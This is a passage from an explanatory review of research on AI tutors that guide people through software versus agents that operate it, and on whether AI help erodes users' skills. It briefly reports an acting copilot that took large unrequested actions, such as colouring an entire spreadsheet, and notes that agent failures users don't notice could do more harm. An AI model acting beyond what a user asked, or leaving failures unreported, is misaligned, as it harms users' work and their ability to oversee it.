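Gemini 3 Flash then coached ten new learners, two for each program, through the same tasks in 36 sessions. The learners shared their screens and talked with the model by voice. They could ask a question at any time, and the model also offered an instruction every 20 seconds. The team chose Flash because it answered in 2.4 seconds on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored higher in the earlier test but took 6.5 seconds, and in a pilot its advice often didn't match what the learner was doing.

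| | Human coach (72 sessions) | Gemini 3 Flash (36 sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress on the first test | 33.49% | 13.33% |
| Average progress on the second test | 88.24% | 45.00% |
| Average gain, in percentage points | 54.75 | 31.67 |
| Tutorials completed | 72 (100%) | 9 (25%) |
| Second tests completed | 49 (68%) | 9 (25%) |

The model's learners improved too, but by much less. The tutorial figures suggest that this is because most of them never finished the lesson. They gave up on 15 of the 36 tutorials and made no progress in five. Their scores on the second test were therefore low both because the model failed to guide them through the task and because they didn't retain what it taught.

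The model was as directive in live sessions as it had been on the transcripts. Direct instruction made up between 38.5% and 56.6% of its coaching, depending on the learner, while the most directive of the 20 human coaches used it 38.2% of the time. The model asked for information in only 2% of its turns, compared with 7% for human coaches. Learners compensated by asking more questions and describing what was on their screens. One learner, P1, had to say "I'm done" before the model would move on.

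Two researchers reviewed all 3,241 turns of these sessions and found 294 breakdowns, about eight per session. In 122 of them, the model misread the current state of the screen (wrong interpretation). In 93, it repeated an instruction that hadn't worked instead of looking for the problem or suggesting another way (repeating instructions). In the other 79, it named a button or menu without giving enough help to find it (insufficient guidance).

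P2, who was learning Blender, ran into the last of these when the model kept telling them to click a button that did not exist. The next stage of the guiding loop is to check whether the step worked, but the model didn't recover from its mistake. Similarly, when P5 couldn't find where to create a pivot table in Excel, the model repeated the same long instruction. Both still got something out of their sessions. P2 gained 80 points or more on three of the four Blender tasks, so people can evidently still learn despite some bad guidance.

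In most of these breakdowns, the model had trouble following the learner. Other evidence suggests that models usually know the procedure. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) compared 20 AI-written software tutorials with human-verified online tutorials for the same tasks. The reviewer, one of the paper's authors, judged 18 of the AI tutorials correct and preferred them for 17 of the tasks, partly because they named the objects on the user's own screen. This is only one person's opinion of 20 tutorials, but it fits the live test. The AI tutorials were also longer, with a median of 252 words against 147, and each offered at least two methods. That may be useful in a written tutorial, but six of the ten learners in the live test found the model's spoken guidance too wordy and full of jargon.

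### How fair the comparison is

The team didn't assign learners to a human or a model at random, and the model's learners started with much lower scores. They had more room to improve, so the raw gains understate the difference between the groups. On average, the human-coached learners made up 82% of the distance between their first score and a perfect one, while the model's learners made up 37%. Thirteen of the human-coached sessions began with a perfect score, and the learner improved in all of the other 59. With the model, the learner improved in 21 of the 34 sessions that left room for improvement.

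But the model's learners may also have started with low scores because they were slower or less motivated. They gave up on 31 of their 36 first tests, compared with 19 of 72 in the other group. Perhaps people try harder when a human coach is silently watching. Some of the difference in results may therefore be due to the learners or the setting rather than the coaching. The coaching may have affected the starting scores too, because each learner did three or four tasks in a row, and most of the first tests came after coaching on an earlier task.

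The human coaches also had the advantage of watching the first test, so they could aim the tutorial at whatever had gone wrong, as the Figma coach did with the bear. Gemini had only ten seconds of context. In the earlier tests, a similar limit applied to the conversation as well as the screen. If the live system worked the same way, a model that spoke every 20 seconds often had no record of its previous instruction and would probably have repeated itself. A longer memory might prevent many of the 93 repetitions, even with the same model.

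Gemini also couldn't draw on the screen, which human coaches did during 27% of their utterances. Chen, Ji and colleagues left drawing out because current models were poor at giving exact positions. If drawing explained much of the difference between Gemini and the human coaches, Gemini should have done worst in the programs where human coaches drew most. The gains below are averages of the individual learners' results.

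| Program | Human coaches' utterances accompanied by drawing | Gain with human coach | Gain with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excel | 0% | 61 | 55 |
| Onshape | 16% | 65 | 22 |
| Blender | 30% | 49 | 74 |
| Figma | 38% | 63 | −5 |
| FL Studio | 51% | 39 | 16 |

In Excel, where no coach drew anything, the model did almost as well as the humans. This makes sense because a coach can refer to cell C2 by name but would struggle to describe a particular bend in a Figma curve. The model did badly in Figma and FL Studio, as expected. But it also did badly in Onshape, where coaches drew less, and in Blender its learners gained more than the human-coached ones. With two learners per program, one person can greatly change a program's average. The Figma average, for example, includes a learner whose score on one task fell by 70 points. The overall gain of 31.67 could easily have been quite different with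 another ten people or another five programs.

Other studies look more directly at pointing. In *'Show It, Don't Just Say It'*, Poh, Hou and colleagues (2026) observed ten experienced users teaching design software to novices through speech, drawing and remote control, the channels an AI tutor might have. They describe the channels' effects as complementary. In *Beyond Chat and Clicks* (2026), 12 people used an assistant that changed the web page they were working on to help them. They finished 25% faster than with a chat assistant and got every task right, compared with 91.7% of tasks with chat. Both results measure how people performed with help present rather than what they learned. In the live coaching test, marks on the screen would mainly have addressed the 79 cases of insufficient guidance.

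Across the 30 learners in both groups, gains correlated positively with how much coaches used diagnosis (0.69) and negatively with how much they used direct instruction (−0.48). Chen, Ji and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. Pooling the groups makes the correlations hard to interpret, because human coaches differed from the model in many ways and anything they did more of will tend to correlate with higher gains. Within each group, the correlation with direct instruction shrinks to about −0.31 for human coaches and −0.10 for the model, which is little evidence of a link in samples this small. Among the model's learners, P7 had the largest average gain and also one of the highest shares of direct instruction.

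The link with diagnosis holds up better, at about 0.46 among the human-coached learners and 0.76 among the model's. There are good reasons to expect diagnosis to help people learn, but it could also be a by-product of learning, since a learner who tries more things gives the coach more to diagnose. The program matters too. Human coaches in FL Studio diagnosed less than those in Excel, and their learners gained less, partly because many already had perfect scores on the first test. The labels also record only that a coach offered a diagnosis, not whether it was correct. That may be why diagnosis made up about 6% of the model's live coaching, not far below the human coaches' 8%, even though the model misread the screen 122 times.

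No group practised without a coach, so some of the 31.67 points may come from trying the same task twice. The second test came straight after the tutorial, and nobody tested the learners again days later. One human-coached learner, L10, was unsure how long the knowledge would last without regular practice.

None of the six models is among the strongest available in late 2026, and there appear to be no published results on this benchmark for newer ones. Newer models are much better at operating programs from screenshots, so they would probably misread the screen less often. It is harder to guess whether they would ask more questions or explain more, since a model can get better at finishing tasks without getting better at teaching.

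### Noticing that someone needs help

The GUIDE benchmark tests whether models can detect from the screen alone that a learner is in trouble, as a good human coach often can before the learner asks. Yang and colleagues collected 120 recordings, 67.5 hours in total, of 54 novices using ten programs for open-ended tasks such as designing a bakery logo or a Gantt chart. The novices said what they were thinking as they worked. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the narration and video to draft labels for short clips, and people checked the labels. The tested models got only 32 frames from each clip.

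The benchmark has three prediction tasks. The model must first pick the user's behaviour state, such as planning, exploring or frustration, and then the user's immediate intent. In the third task, it must predict whether the user needs help and, if so, what kind.

| Prediction | Options | Chance level | Best score from video alone | Best score with added context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour state | 9 | 11% | 44.6% | 45.6%, given the previous state |
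| Intent | 4 | 25% | 71.4% | 72.6%, given the state |
| Whether the user needs help | 2 | 50% | 69.8% | 87.9%, given the state and intent |
| What kind of help | 4 | 25% | 55.0% | 82.8%, given the state and intent |

All of the best scores from video alone are above chance. On whether the user needs help, however, the best score, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, is only about four points higher than a program would get by always answering yes, because users needed help in 66% of those clips. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score on the other three predictions but flagged only 9% of the cases in which the user needed help. When it did flag one, it was right 88% of the time. An assistant built on it would rarely interrupt users without cause, but it would miss most of those who needed help.

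The models were worst at recognising the user states that matter most to a coach. They recognised frustration 7% of the time and debugging (looking for the cause of a problem) 4% of the time, both below the 11% expected from random guessing.

InternVideo2.5, a small open model, gained the most from being told the user's state and intent. Its score on the kind of help needed rose by 50.2 points, from about chance level. Yang and colleagues take such gains as evidence that assistants need a structured understanding of the user. That seems right, but the added labels nearly revealed whether the user needed help. The user needed help in 415 of the 416 clips with the frustration label. Still, a live assistant could get much of the same context by asking users what they are trying to do, which the models in the coaching study seldom did.

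The newest model in these tests dates from 2025, and there appear to be no later results for GUIDE. The test is also harder than a real assistant's job in one respect, because a few frames per second show little of how someone moves the mouse, which software on the user's computer could record directly. *The Frustrometer* (2026) describes an attempt to detect when 14 people were stuck on tasks with interactive charts, using eye tracking, mouse movements and the skin's electrical response. The best combination was about 70% accurate, and mouse movements alone did nearly as well. That figure isn't comparable with GUIDE's, since recognising one state is easier than choosing among nine. Participants also differed in how they showed they were stuck, so a guide that relied on such signals would have to learn each user's habits.

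## Experiments that compare guiding with acting

Coaching tests measure how well a model can guide someone, but not whether the person would have been better off letting an agent do the task. Khurana, Su and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct experiment on that question in *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me*. They built one assistant that guides and one that acts, and had the same 20 people use both in the spreadsheet program Google Sheets and the interface design program Figma. People got much further with the guide, but the acting agent was weak. Acting mode does far better in experiments with stronger agents.

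### The two copilots

AutoCopilot ("Do It For Me") is the acting agent. When the user types a request, GPT-4 identifies what they want and extracts details such as the column and the threshold. AutoCopilot then selects the best match from a set of functions that the researchers wrote for the study's tasks, fills in the details and runs it. It answers follow-up questions in short text and gives no step-by-step guidance.

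GuidedCopilot ("Do It With Me") combines guiding with acting. It uses the program's documentation and the web to turn the request into a list of steps, with pictures of the buttons and menus involved. It also offers to do some steps itself. For each program, the researchers wrote functions for 25 operations they considered trivial or repetitive, such as sorting data in Sheets or creating a button in Figma. The user chooses whether to run a function and can correct the details first.

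### What happened in Sheets and Figma

Nine of the 20 participants had a background in computer science, nine used spreadsheets often, and none had used Figma before. Each person did two tasks in each program, one with each copilot, in a session of about an hour. The researchers varied the order.

In one Sheets task, much like the stock-list example, participants had to colour the quantities above 40 in column C of an inventory sheet, then fill column D with product names from another sheet. The other task was to find the five best-selling products and chart their sales by region in pink. In Figma, participants built either an interactive project timeline or a login page that led to a product page.

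For each task, the researchers wrote down an ideal sequence of steps. Completion is the share of those steps a participant carried out. Accuracy is how correctly the participant used the program's features in the part of the task they completed.

| | AutoCopilot | GuidedCopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Average completion in Sheets (range) | 35.0% (0–50%) | 88.5% (70–100%) |
| Average completion in Figma (range) | 20.0% (0–50%) | 55.0% (30–75%) |
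| Average accuracy in Sheets | 12.0% | 82.0% |
| Average accuracy in Figma | 5.0% | 40.0% |
| Trial-and-error attempts, both programs | 192 | 89 |

Nobody finished a task with AutoCopilot, while 11 people finished their Sheets task with GuidedCopilot. Khurana and colleagues write that six also finished in Figma, but this conflicts with the highest Figma score they report, 75%.

AutoCopilot sometimes made large mistakes, such as colouring the entire sheet in the inventory task. About three-quarters of the 192 attempts involved undoing something AutoCopilot had done, and six people gave up on it. With GuidedCopilot, only 15% of the attempts were corrections, and more than half were adjustments such as resizing a shape.

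Participants' opinions followed the same pattern. Eighteen of the 20 felt more in control with GuidedCopilot in Sheets, and 16 did in Figma. P12 said AutoCopilot "had a mind of its own". Sixteen people thought GuidedCopilot was better for learning the steps, and 11 felt dependent on AutoCopilot and doubted they could do a similar task alone.

Six participants, mostly men who worked in computer science, preferred AutoCopilot. They expected it to save time, and they were comfortable fixing a flawed template. P17 didn't care how to make shapes in Figma and said, "I just want to get the work done". P19, who was over 55, also preferred full automation because they lacked the patience to experiment. Both wanted the result rather than the skill, a position Maes defended in 1997 with the example of the car mechanic.

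Six people are too few to link the preference to age, sex or profession, and P14, another computer science professional, abandoned AutoCopilot after failing to fix its web page. The paper also gives no completion times, so it is unclear whether AutoCopilot saved anyone time. Still, some people preferred an agent that never finished a task for anyone, so more of them would presumably have preferred a better one.

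### How much of the gap came from a weak agent

AutoCopilot could match a request to only one prepared function, and every task in the study had several parts. If a user pasted in the whole inventory task, AutoCopilot might find the function for colouring cells and do nothing about the product names. It might also confuse the details of the two parts and colour the wrong cells. Khurana and colleagues intended these failures to reflect how real copilots performed at the time. A user could have made a separate request for each part, but nobody completed more than 50% of the steps in either program.

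GuidedCopilot had similar functions, but it first broke the request into steps and then looked for a function to match each one. If AutoCopilot had done the same and run the functions in order, it would probably have been a much stronger agent without guiding anyone. The experiment therefore compares planning with not planning, as well as guiding with acting.

The scoring may also have favoured GuidedCopilot. In the sales task, the scored steps were sorting the data, creating a bar chart and making it pink. GuidedCopilot had functions for the first two, so some of the 88.5% may be the copilot's own work. In the inventory task, participants got credit for using Conditional Formatting with a "Greater than" rule. A script that coloured the right cells directly would have done what the user asked, but the paper doesn't explain how the researchers would have scored it.

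The statistical tests are also odd. Khurana and colleagues describe a paired t-test, which compares each person's two scores. With 20 people, a paired test has 19 degrees of freedom, a number that depends on how many independent observations there are. The paper reports degrees of freedom such as 37.6 and 37.9, which fit a test on two separate groups of 20. This hardly matters in Sheets, where the lowest completion score with GuidedCopilot was higher than the highest with AutoCopilot. The gap is real, but its cause is hard to determine.

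The evidence on learning is thinner, and most of it is opinions that participants gave just after using the copilots. The researchers also observed that half of the participants applied what they had learned about Figma from GuidedCopilot to later tasks. For example, P03 started with GuidedCopilot and later reused what it had taught about frames and buttons, while P08 started with AutoCopilot and kept copying and pasting requests. These observations are better evidence than ratings, but participants always had a copilot available, so the study didn't test what they could do unaided.

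### The Photoshop follow-up

Some participants also had complaints about GuidedCopilot. P11 couldn't find where to put a lookup formula in Sheets and wanted the program to highlight the place. Five people struggled with the suggested steps, and some advanced users wanted fewer of them. In response, the researchers designed two additions. One skipped any step the user had already done, and the other played a short clip inside Photoshop of what to do next. The researchers tried the additions on ten people, four of them experienced with Photoshop, who were asked to add a moon and its reflection to a scene in the web version.

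A researcher simulated the intelligent part of both by watching the user's progress, deciding which step to show, playing clips prepared in advance, and carrying out any step the user asked the system to automate.

All ten participants found the clips helpful, and all four experienced users liked having steps skipped. Participant D06 liked how the instructions moved on automatically and said, "I don't have to check if I completed that step".

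An automated guide would have to earn that trust by recognising what the user has just done. A person did this in the follow-up, but Gemini 3 Flash had difficulty with it in the live coaching test. The follow-up also had no acting agent for comparison, and it collected people's reactions without measuring how well they did the task. It is useful as a description of the guide people would like to have.

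### A weak agent and a strong one in the same study

*AXIS* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results for acting mode. Its agent, also called AXIS, operates Microsoft Word mainly by calling the program's functions, and clicks only when no suitable function is available. Before the tests, the agent explored Word using help documents and practice files and built a library of 73 operations, some of which combine several others.

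For the user study, the team recruited 20 people aged 18 to 40 through social media, all of whom had used Word before. The study included three easy tasks, such as inserting a header and footer, and two harder ones. One of the harder tasks was the kind of request AutoCopilot failed on: insert a table, change the paper size, turn the text vertical and add a watermark.

Participants first worked by hand. They then typed task descriptions for two agents, AXIS and a "UI agent" that mostly clicked through Word's menus.

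| | By hand | UI agent | AXIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, easy tasks | 61.8 s | 104.6 s | 18.2 s |
| Success, easy tasks | 100% | 75% | 98.3% |
| Average time, harder tasks | 167.6 s | 155.5 s | 57.1 s |
| Success, harder tasks | 97.5% | 45% | 95% |

AXIS cut task time by 65 to 70% compared with working by hand, and was nearly as accurate. Lu and colleagues also report that it reduced mental workload by 38 to 53% on NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire. Average mental demand, one of the questionnaire's scales, fell from 70 to 7.5 out of 100 on the harder tasks.

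The workload figure is hard to interpret because the published ratings cover the two agents together. A simple average of the six scales also gives larger reductions, about half on the easy tasks and two-thirds on the harder ones. All participants worked by hand first, which may have made the agents feel easier by contrast but probably had little effect on how fast the agents ran.

A bigger limitation here is that nobody in the study had a guide. It compared AXIS with people working alone in a familiar program, on tasks they could nearly always complete, whereas everyone in Khurana and colleagues' study was new to Figma. AXIS might have had an even larger advantage over complete beginners, but beginners also have the most to gain from a guide.

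The UI agent shows how much reliability can change the result, even among agents that operate the software for the user. The same people gave it the same tasks as AXIS, yet it was slower than working by hand on the easy tasks and failed more than half of the harder ones. If Lu and colleagues had tested only that agent, they might have concluded that people should keep doing the work themselves.

How reliable an acting agent must be to save time depends on how fast it is compared with the user. Suppose the agent takes time *a*, the user takes time *m*, and the agent succeeds with probability *p*. If the user notices every failure at once and then does the task by hand, the average time with the agent is *a* + (1 − *p*)*m*, which is less than *m* only if *p* is greater than *a*/*m*. On the harder Word tasks, this threshold was 34% for AXIS, which succeeded 95% of the time, and 93% for the UI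 agent, which succeeded 45% of the time. On the easy tasks, the UI agent was slower than the user, so it couldn't have saved time even with perfect reliability.

The threshold rises when users have to clean up after failures. If cleaning up takes as long as doing the task, AXIS needs to succeed 67% of the time rather than 34%. AutoCopilot never completed a whole task and left its users a lot to clean up, so working faster could not have made up for its failures. The same calculation applies to the choice between acting and guiding if *m* is the time the user takes with a guide. The calculation leaves out failures that the user doesn't notice, which could do much more harm.

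The two studies are compatible. Khurana and colleagues found that a guide with some automation beats an acting agent that usually fails, while Lu and colleagues found that an acting agent that usually succeeds beats working alone. Neither study compared a good guide with a good acting agent.

### Comparisons with stronger agents

An experiment with programmers comes a little closer to that comparison. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) had 20 students work with GitHub Copilot and with OpenHands. Copilot suggested code and answered questions, but the user had to set up the software and run the code. OpenHands did all of this itself. Copilot leaves more of the work to the user, though it isn't quite a guide, since it writes much of the code.

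Students solved 60% of the tasks correctly with OpenHands and 25% with Copilot. Those who succeeded spent 12.5 minutes of their own time with OpenHands and 25.1 minutes with Copilot, but OpenHands took 27.9 minutes including the agent's running time. OpenHands therefore reduced the time that needed the user's attention but not the total time, which helps only if the user has something else to do. Of the participants, 55% said they understood Copilot's output better, and participants tended to prefer Copilot for future work even though they solved fewer tasks with it. They all used Copilot regularly and had never used a coding agent, so habit may explain some of that preference.

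In 2026, *Beyond Chat and Clicks* compared guiding and acting on the same eight tasks. Twelve people used its two forms of guidance, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser did the tasks by itself six times. The agent was fastest but got only 79.2% of the answers right, compared with more than 90% for people with either form of guidance. Most of the difference in accuracy came from DataVoyager, a tool for exploring data with charts. In TensorFlow Playground, where users build small neural networks, the differences in accuracy weren't statistically significant.

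This result favours guiding, but the agent worked without a user. In ordinary use, the person who asked for the answer could question it or have the agent try again. The guided participants checked their own work as they did it. A fairer comparison would give the acting agent a user too, and count the time that user spends checking.

Other recent experiments keep a person involved, but they compare ways of supervising an agent that operates the software. *HiLSVA* (Ai, Do and Wang, 2026) describes an agent for ParaView, a program that turns scientific data into images. The agent uses GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Users can edit its plan before it starts, take over the program themselves, or return to an earlier step. Twelve people tried three levels of autonomy. They took an average of 9.83 minutes at the highest level and 11.67 and 13.50 minutes at the other two, but the differences weren't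 statistically significant. When they could choose the level for a final task, seven chose full autonomy.

In Khurana and colleagues' study, only about a third preferred full automation. The two studies used different programs and participants, so their figures aren't strictly comparable, but they fit the idea that people hand over more when the agent usually succeeds. The ParaView users also knew they could inspect and undo each step, whereas AutoCopilot's users had to manage that themselves.

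An acting agent may be able to provide some of what people liked about GuidedCopilot. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) tested Pista, an acting agent that lets users examine its steps and explore alternatives, on 16 people. They succeeded about as often with Pista as with an ordinary spreadsheet agent (53% against 50%), but found Pista significantly more helpful. They called the ordinary agent a "black box", much as AutoCopilot's users had complained that they couldn't understand what went wrong. A more transparent acting agent may satisfy people who mainly want to see and steer the work, but it may not satisfy those who want to learn the program.

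Agents have nearly solved routine tasks in Word and Excel, but they still often fail in specialist programs. In *TutorialGUI* (November 2026), GPT-5.5 completed an average of 20% of tasks across six specialist applications without extra help, and about 48% when given material drawn from tutorials, including reference images. The improvement was greatest in the mathematics program KAlgebra, from 13% to 81%. So the same model can be a poor acting agent or a good one, depending on the program and on whether it has instructions to follow. Someone choosing between guiding and acting needs to know how reliable the agent is at the particular task, rather than on average across all software.

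An agent needs the same knowledge of the program to guide someone as to operate it, so an agent that can't find a working procedure will also give bad directions. But a person can sometimes fill gaps in the directions, as P2 did with Blender in the live coaching test, whereas an acting agent has to recover from its mistakes by itself.

### What finished tasks leave out

All of these comparisons measure work that people did with an assistant available. This gives a sufficiently reliable acting agent an advantage, because even an excellent guide has to wait for the user to click. The advantage could disappear if the comparisons measured what users can do without help a week later, since someone who watched an agent finish the inventory sheet perfectly might still not know that Conditional Formatting exists.

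*DigitalCoach* came closer to measuring this by testing learners before and after each lesson, but it had no acting agent. Khurana and colleagues included one but didn't test what people could do without help. They recommend guidance for people who want to learn the software. That is plausible, but their experiment can't establish how much more those people would learn.

A better experiment would use the same capable agent in both modes, assign people to a mode at random, and test them later without the agent. AgeMate would suit this because its two modes differ only in who taps the screen. Any difference between the groups would therefore be much easier to explain.

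## What happens to skill when the AI does the work

An agent can improve what a user gets done today but leave them less able to use the software next month, because it may take over the steps they would have learned from. Someone who colours the stock list without an agent has to find the right menu, perhaps colours the total by mistake, and then has to work out why. This is slow, and the sheet may end up worse than the agent's, but the user gets practice. Working alone doesn't always teach more, though. A beginner who gives up before finding Conditional Formatting learns very little, and might have learned something from looking at a finished sheet.

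Nobody can tell from the sheet alone which of these happened, because its quality depends on both the user and the agent. Finding out requires testing the user unaided, preferably after a delay and on a slightly different task, and comparing the result with the user's own earlier ability or with similar people who had no help. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) defines *Y* as the immediate output, *K*₀ as what a person can do unaided before a period of AI use, and *K*₁ as what they can do unaided afterwards. Learning is *K*₁ − *K*₀, which can be positive, zero or negative even when *Y* is high. AI companies' usage records cover millions of conversations but contain only *Y*.

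Researchers have tested how people perform without AI after it helped them with programming, mathematics and puzzles. The closest equivalent for software with menus and tools is the retest in *DigitalCoach*, which had no uncoached group for comparison.

### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

The trial most like learning a new program is Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), carried out at Anthropic. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made functions for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, with written instructions and examples. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and would write a complete, correct solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

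The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did worse than about 77% of the people without it. The estimate is rough because there were only 52 participants, and the usual formula gives a range of about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. Anthropic reports the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without, a slightly wider gap than 4.15 points implies.

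The AI group got little in return. They finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. However, all of them completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, AI saved much more time, but the people without it were getting stuck on ordinary Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for the main study, which probably removed much of the assistant's advantage.

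The quiz asked people to find errors, read code and explain concepts, but not to write code, so it measured something closer to judging skill than to operating skill. The gap was widest on the questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to people without AI making more errors during the tasks and having to fix them. This suggests that users may not be able to hand over the operating and keep the judging, because people seem to have learned to spot mistakes partly by making them.

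Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
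| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, close to the group that had no AI, while those in the first three averaged about 33%. Handing over everything was only two and a half minutes faster than asking about concepts. The slowest and lowest-scoring group wrote some of their own code but relied on the assistant whenever their code went wrong. So how much people typed themselves is a poor measure of what they learned.

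These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach. Those who asked good questions may have been better learners to begin with, and Anthropic says the analysis doesn't establish cause. It is also hard to conclude that the last three approaches preserved learning, because the 12 people who used them were the most engaged half of the AI group, and they were compared with everyone in the other group, including its least engaged members. If the most engaged people would have scored above the other group's average without the assistant, using it may have reduced how much even they learned.

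### Answers and hints in mathematics

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024, published in *PNAS* in 2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues assigned students to different kinds of help instead of letting them choose. The study took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes and four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, others used the same model with instructions to give hints and withhold solutions, and a third group had no AI. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

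According to Fan's summary of the results, students with the plain chatbot did 48% better than the no-AI group on the practice problems and 17% worse on the exam. Those with the hint version did 127% better in practice, and their exam scores showed no detectable difference from the no-AI group's. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have judged both chatbots a success. Hints seem to have prevented most or all of the harm, but the improvement in practice didn't carry over to the exam, so a guide that gives hints may not teach more than unassisted practice would.

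According to Knowledge at Wharton, the students who used AI, even the high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning. Asking users whether a guide taught them something, as many of the software studies did, is therefore a weak substitute for testing them.

A newer paper, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller effect in adults. Its three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension, included 1,222 people. In the first, one group solved 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions in advance, so participants could get them by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and set three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone throughout (*d* = −0.45), and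 skipped 20%, compared with 11%.

A flaw in the design probably caused part of that gap. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who couldn't do fractions could pass this check by using the AI. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 with AI. For the second experiment, the team gave everyone a short test before any help and used the results to decide whom to exclude. They also gave the control group a sidebar with worked solutions it had already seen, then removed it at the point when the AI group lost access to the AI. Among the 585 people in the analysis, the AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%. This effect (*d* = −0.20) is less than half the size of the one in the first experiment, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

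People probably didn't forget how to do fractions in 15 minutes. Many of those with AI had mostly read answers, so they may have been less warmed up than the people working alone, who had just done 11 practice problems. They may also have been less willing to try once the help was gone, since everyone received the same pay however many problems they solved. Liu and colleagues emphasise this loss of persistence, but it is the less secure of their two findings.

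### How long the difference lasts

A quiz minutes after a task can miss what people forget later. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested 55 computer science students twice. The students wrote three short functions in C, using either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on their code, and the web-search group scored 69%. But on ten questions about the tasks, answered without seeing their code, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the web-search group 53%. Two days later, the scores were 39% and 52%.

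Both groups forgot very little in two days, so the ChatGPT users had evidently learned less to begin with, rather than forgotten more. They also regarded only 45% of the submitted code as their own, compared with 81% in the other group. But some of the questions were about details of the solutions, which people remember better if they worked them out themselves. Bergh and Vassar didn't ask the students to write anything new, so it isn't clear how much of the gap would have shown up in their next program.

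The direction of the effect varies across other studies with delayed tests. Bergh and Vassar cite earlier work on beginners in Python, which found better performance with AI and no significant difference in retention, either immediately or after a week. Fan describes a study by Barcaui of 120 people, in which those with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than traditional learners on a surprise test 45 days later. Fan also describes a study by Contractor and Reyes with the opposite result. In a supervised test of 211 people, access to an assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. AI help can therefore leave people with either more skill or less, so it is important to know what the people who gained were doing.

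### The mode people get and the work they keep

Fan distinguishes between the condition a designer or researcher assigns, such as an interface that gives answers or one that gives hints, and how the person and the AI actually divide the thinking, including the planning, checking and correcting. The interface influences that division but doesn't determine it. A user in guiding mode can follow every click without wondering why, while a user in acting mode can open the finished rule, work out what it does and try to rebuild it. The two people in Shen and Tamkin's study who questioned the assistant about the code it had written for them did something similar.

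In Fan's review, three experiments, including Bastani and colleagues' trial, randomly assigned the form of help, but none randomly assigned how the person and the assistant divided the thinking. The evidence that an assistant's design affects learning is therefore good, but the evidence about why is much weaker. Contractor and Reyes found that the gains went mostly to people who had the assistant explain concepts, while people who had it write text lost their gains when they no longer had the assistant. But participants in that study, like those in Shen and Tamkin's, chose how to use the assistant rather than being randomly assigned a way to use it.

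After the second fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used the AI.

| Group | People | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Used AI for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Had AI but reported not using it | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Control group, no AI | 277 | 77% | 7% |

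The people who ignored the AI did the same work as the control group but scored 12 points higher. The AI can hardly have caused that. More likely, people who choose not to ask for answers are more able or more determined than average, and the short test at the start was too easy to detect the difference. If so, the people who did ask were probably less able or less determined than average, so asking wouldn't account for all of their low score. The six-point gap between the full groups doesn't have this problem, because the researchers decided at random who got the AI.

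Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, came closer to controlling how much people used AI by deducting points each time they used it. Their 124 participants did puzzles in which they used five clues to put six objects in order. During the middle 20 minutes, two groups could press a button that revealed the correct place of one object. One group lost 0.1 points per request and the other lost 0.18. A third group had no button. Everyone also did puzzles without help before and after this phase.

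People charged the lower price for AI help requested it about twice as often as those charged the higher price (6.7 requests compared with 3.3). All three groups got faster. The number of objects they placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, 1.66 in the high-price group and 1.32 in the low-price group. This order is consistent with help displacing practice, but the evidence is weak. The difference between the no-AI and low-price groups was significant only in a one-sided test at the lenient 10% level, perhaps partly because 33 of the 82 people who could request help never did. In the final phase, all groups were equally accurate, but the low-price group took longer.

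Wu and colleagues also used each person's speed in the middle phase to predict their speed afterwards. The predictions were too high for people who had requested help and too low for those who hadn't. An assistant that judged a user's skill from tasks they did together would overestimate it in the same way, and might withdraw its help too early.

In a separate statistical model, the share of time people spent on a puzzle before asking for help predicted how much they improved, but the number of requests didn't once the researchers accounted for initial ability and how long people worked alone. This suggests that asking late may be less harmful than asking early. However, the participants decided when to ask, so the result may only show that persistent people learn more.

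### Practice over months and years

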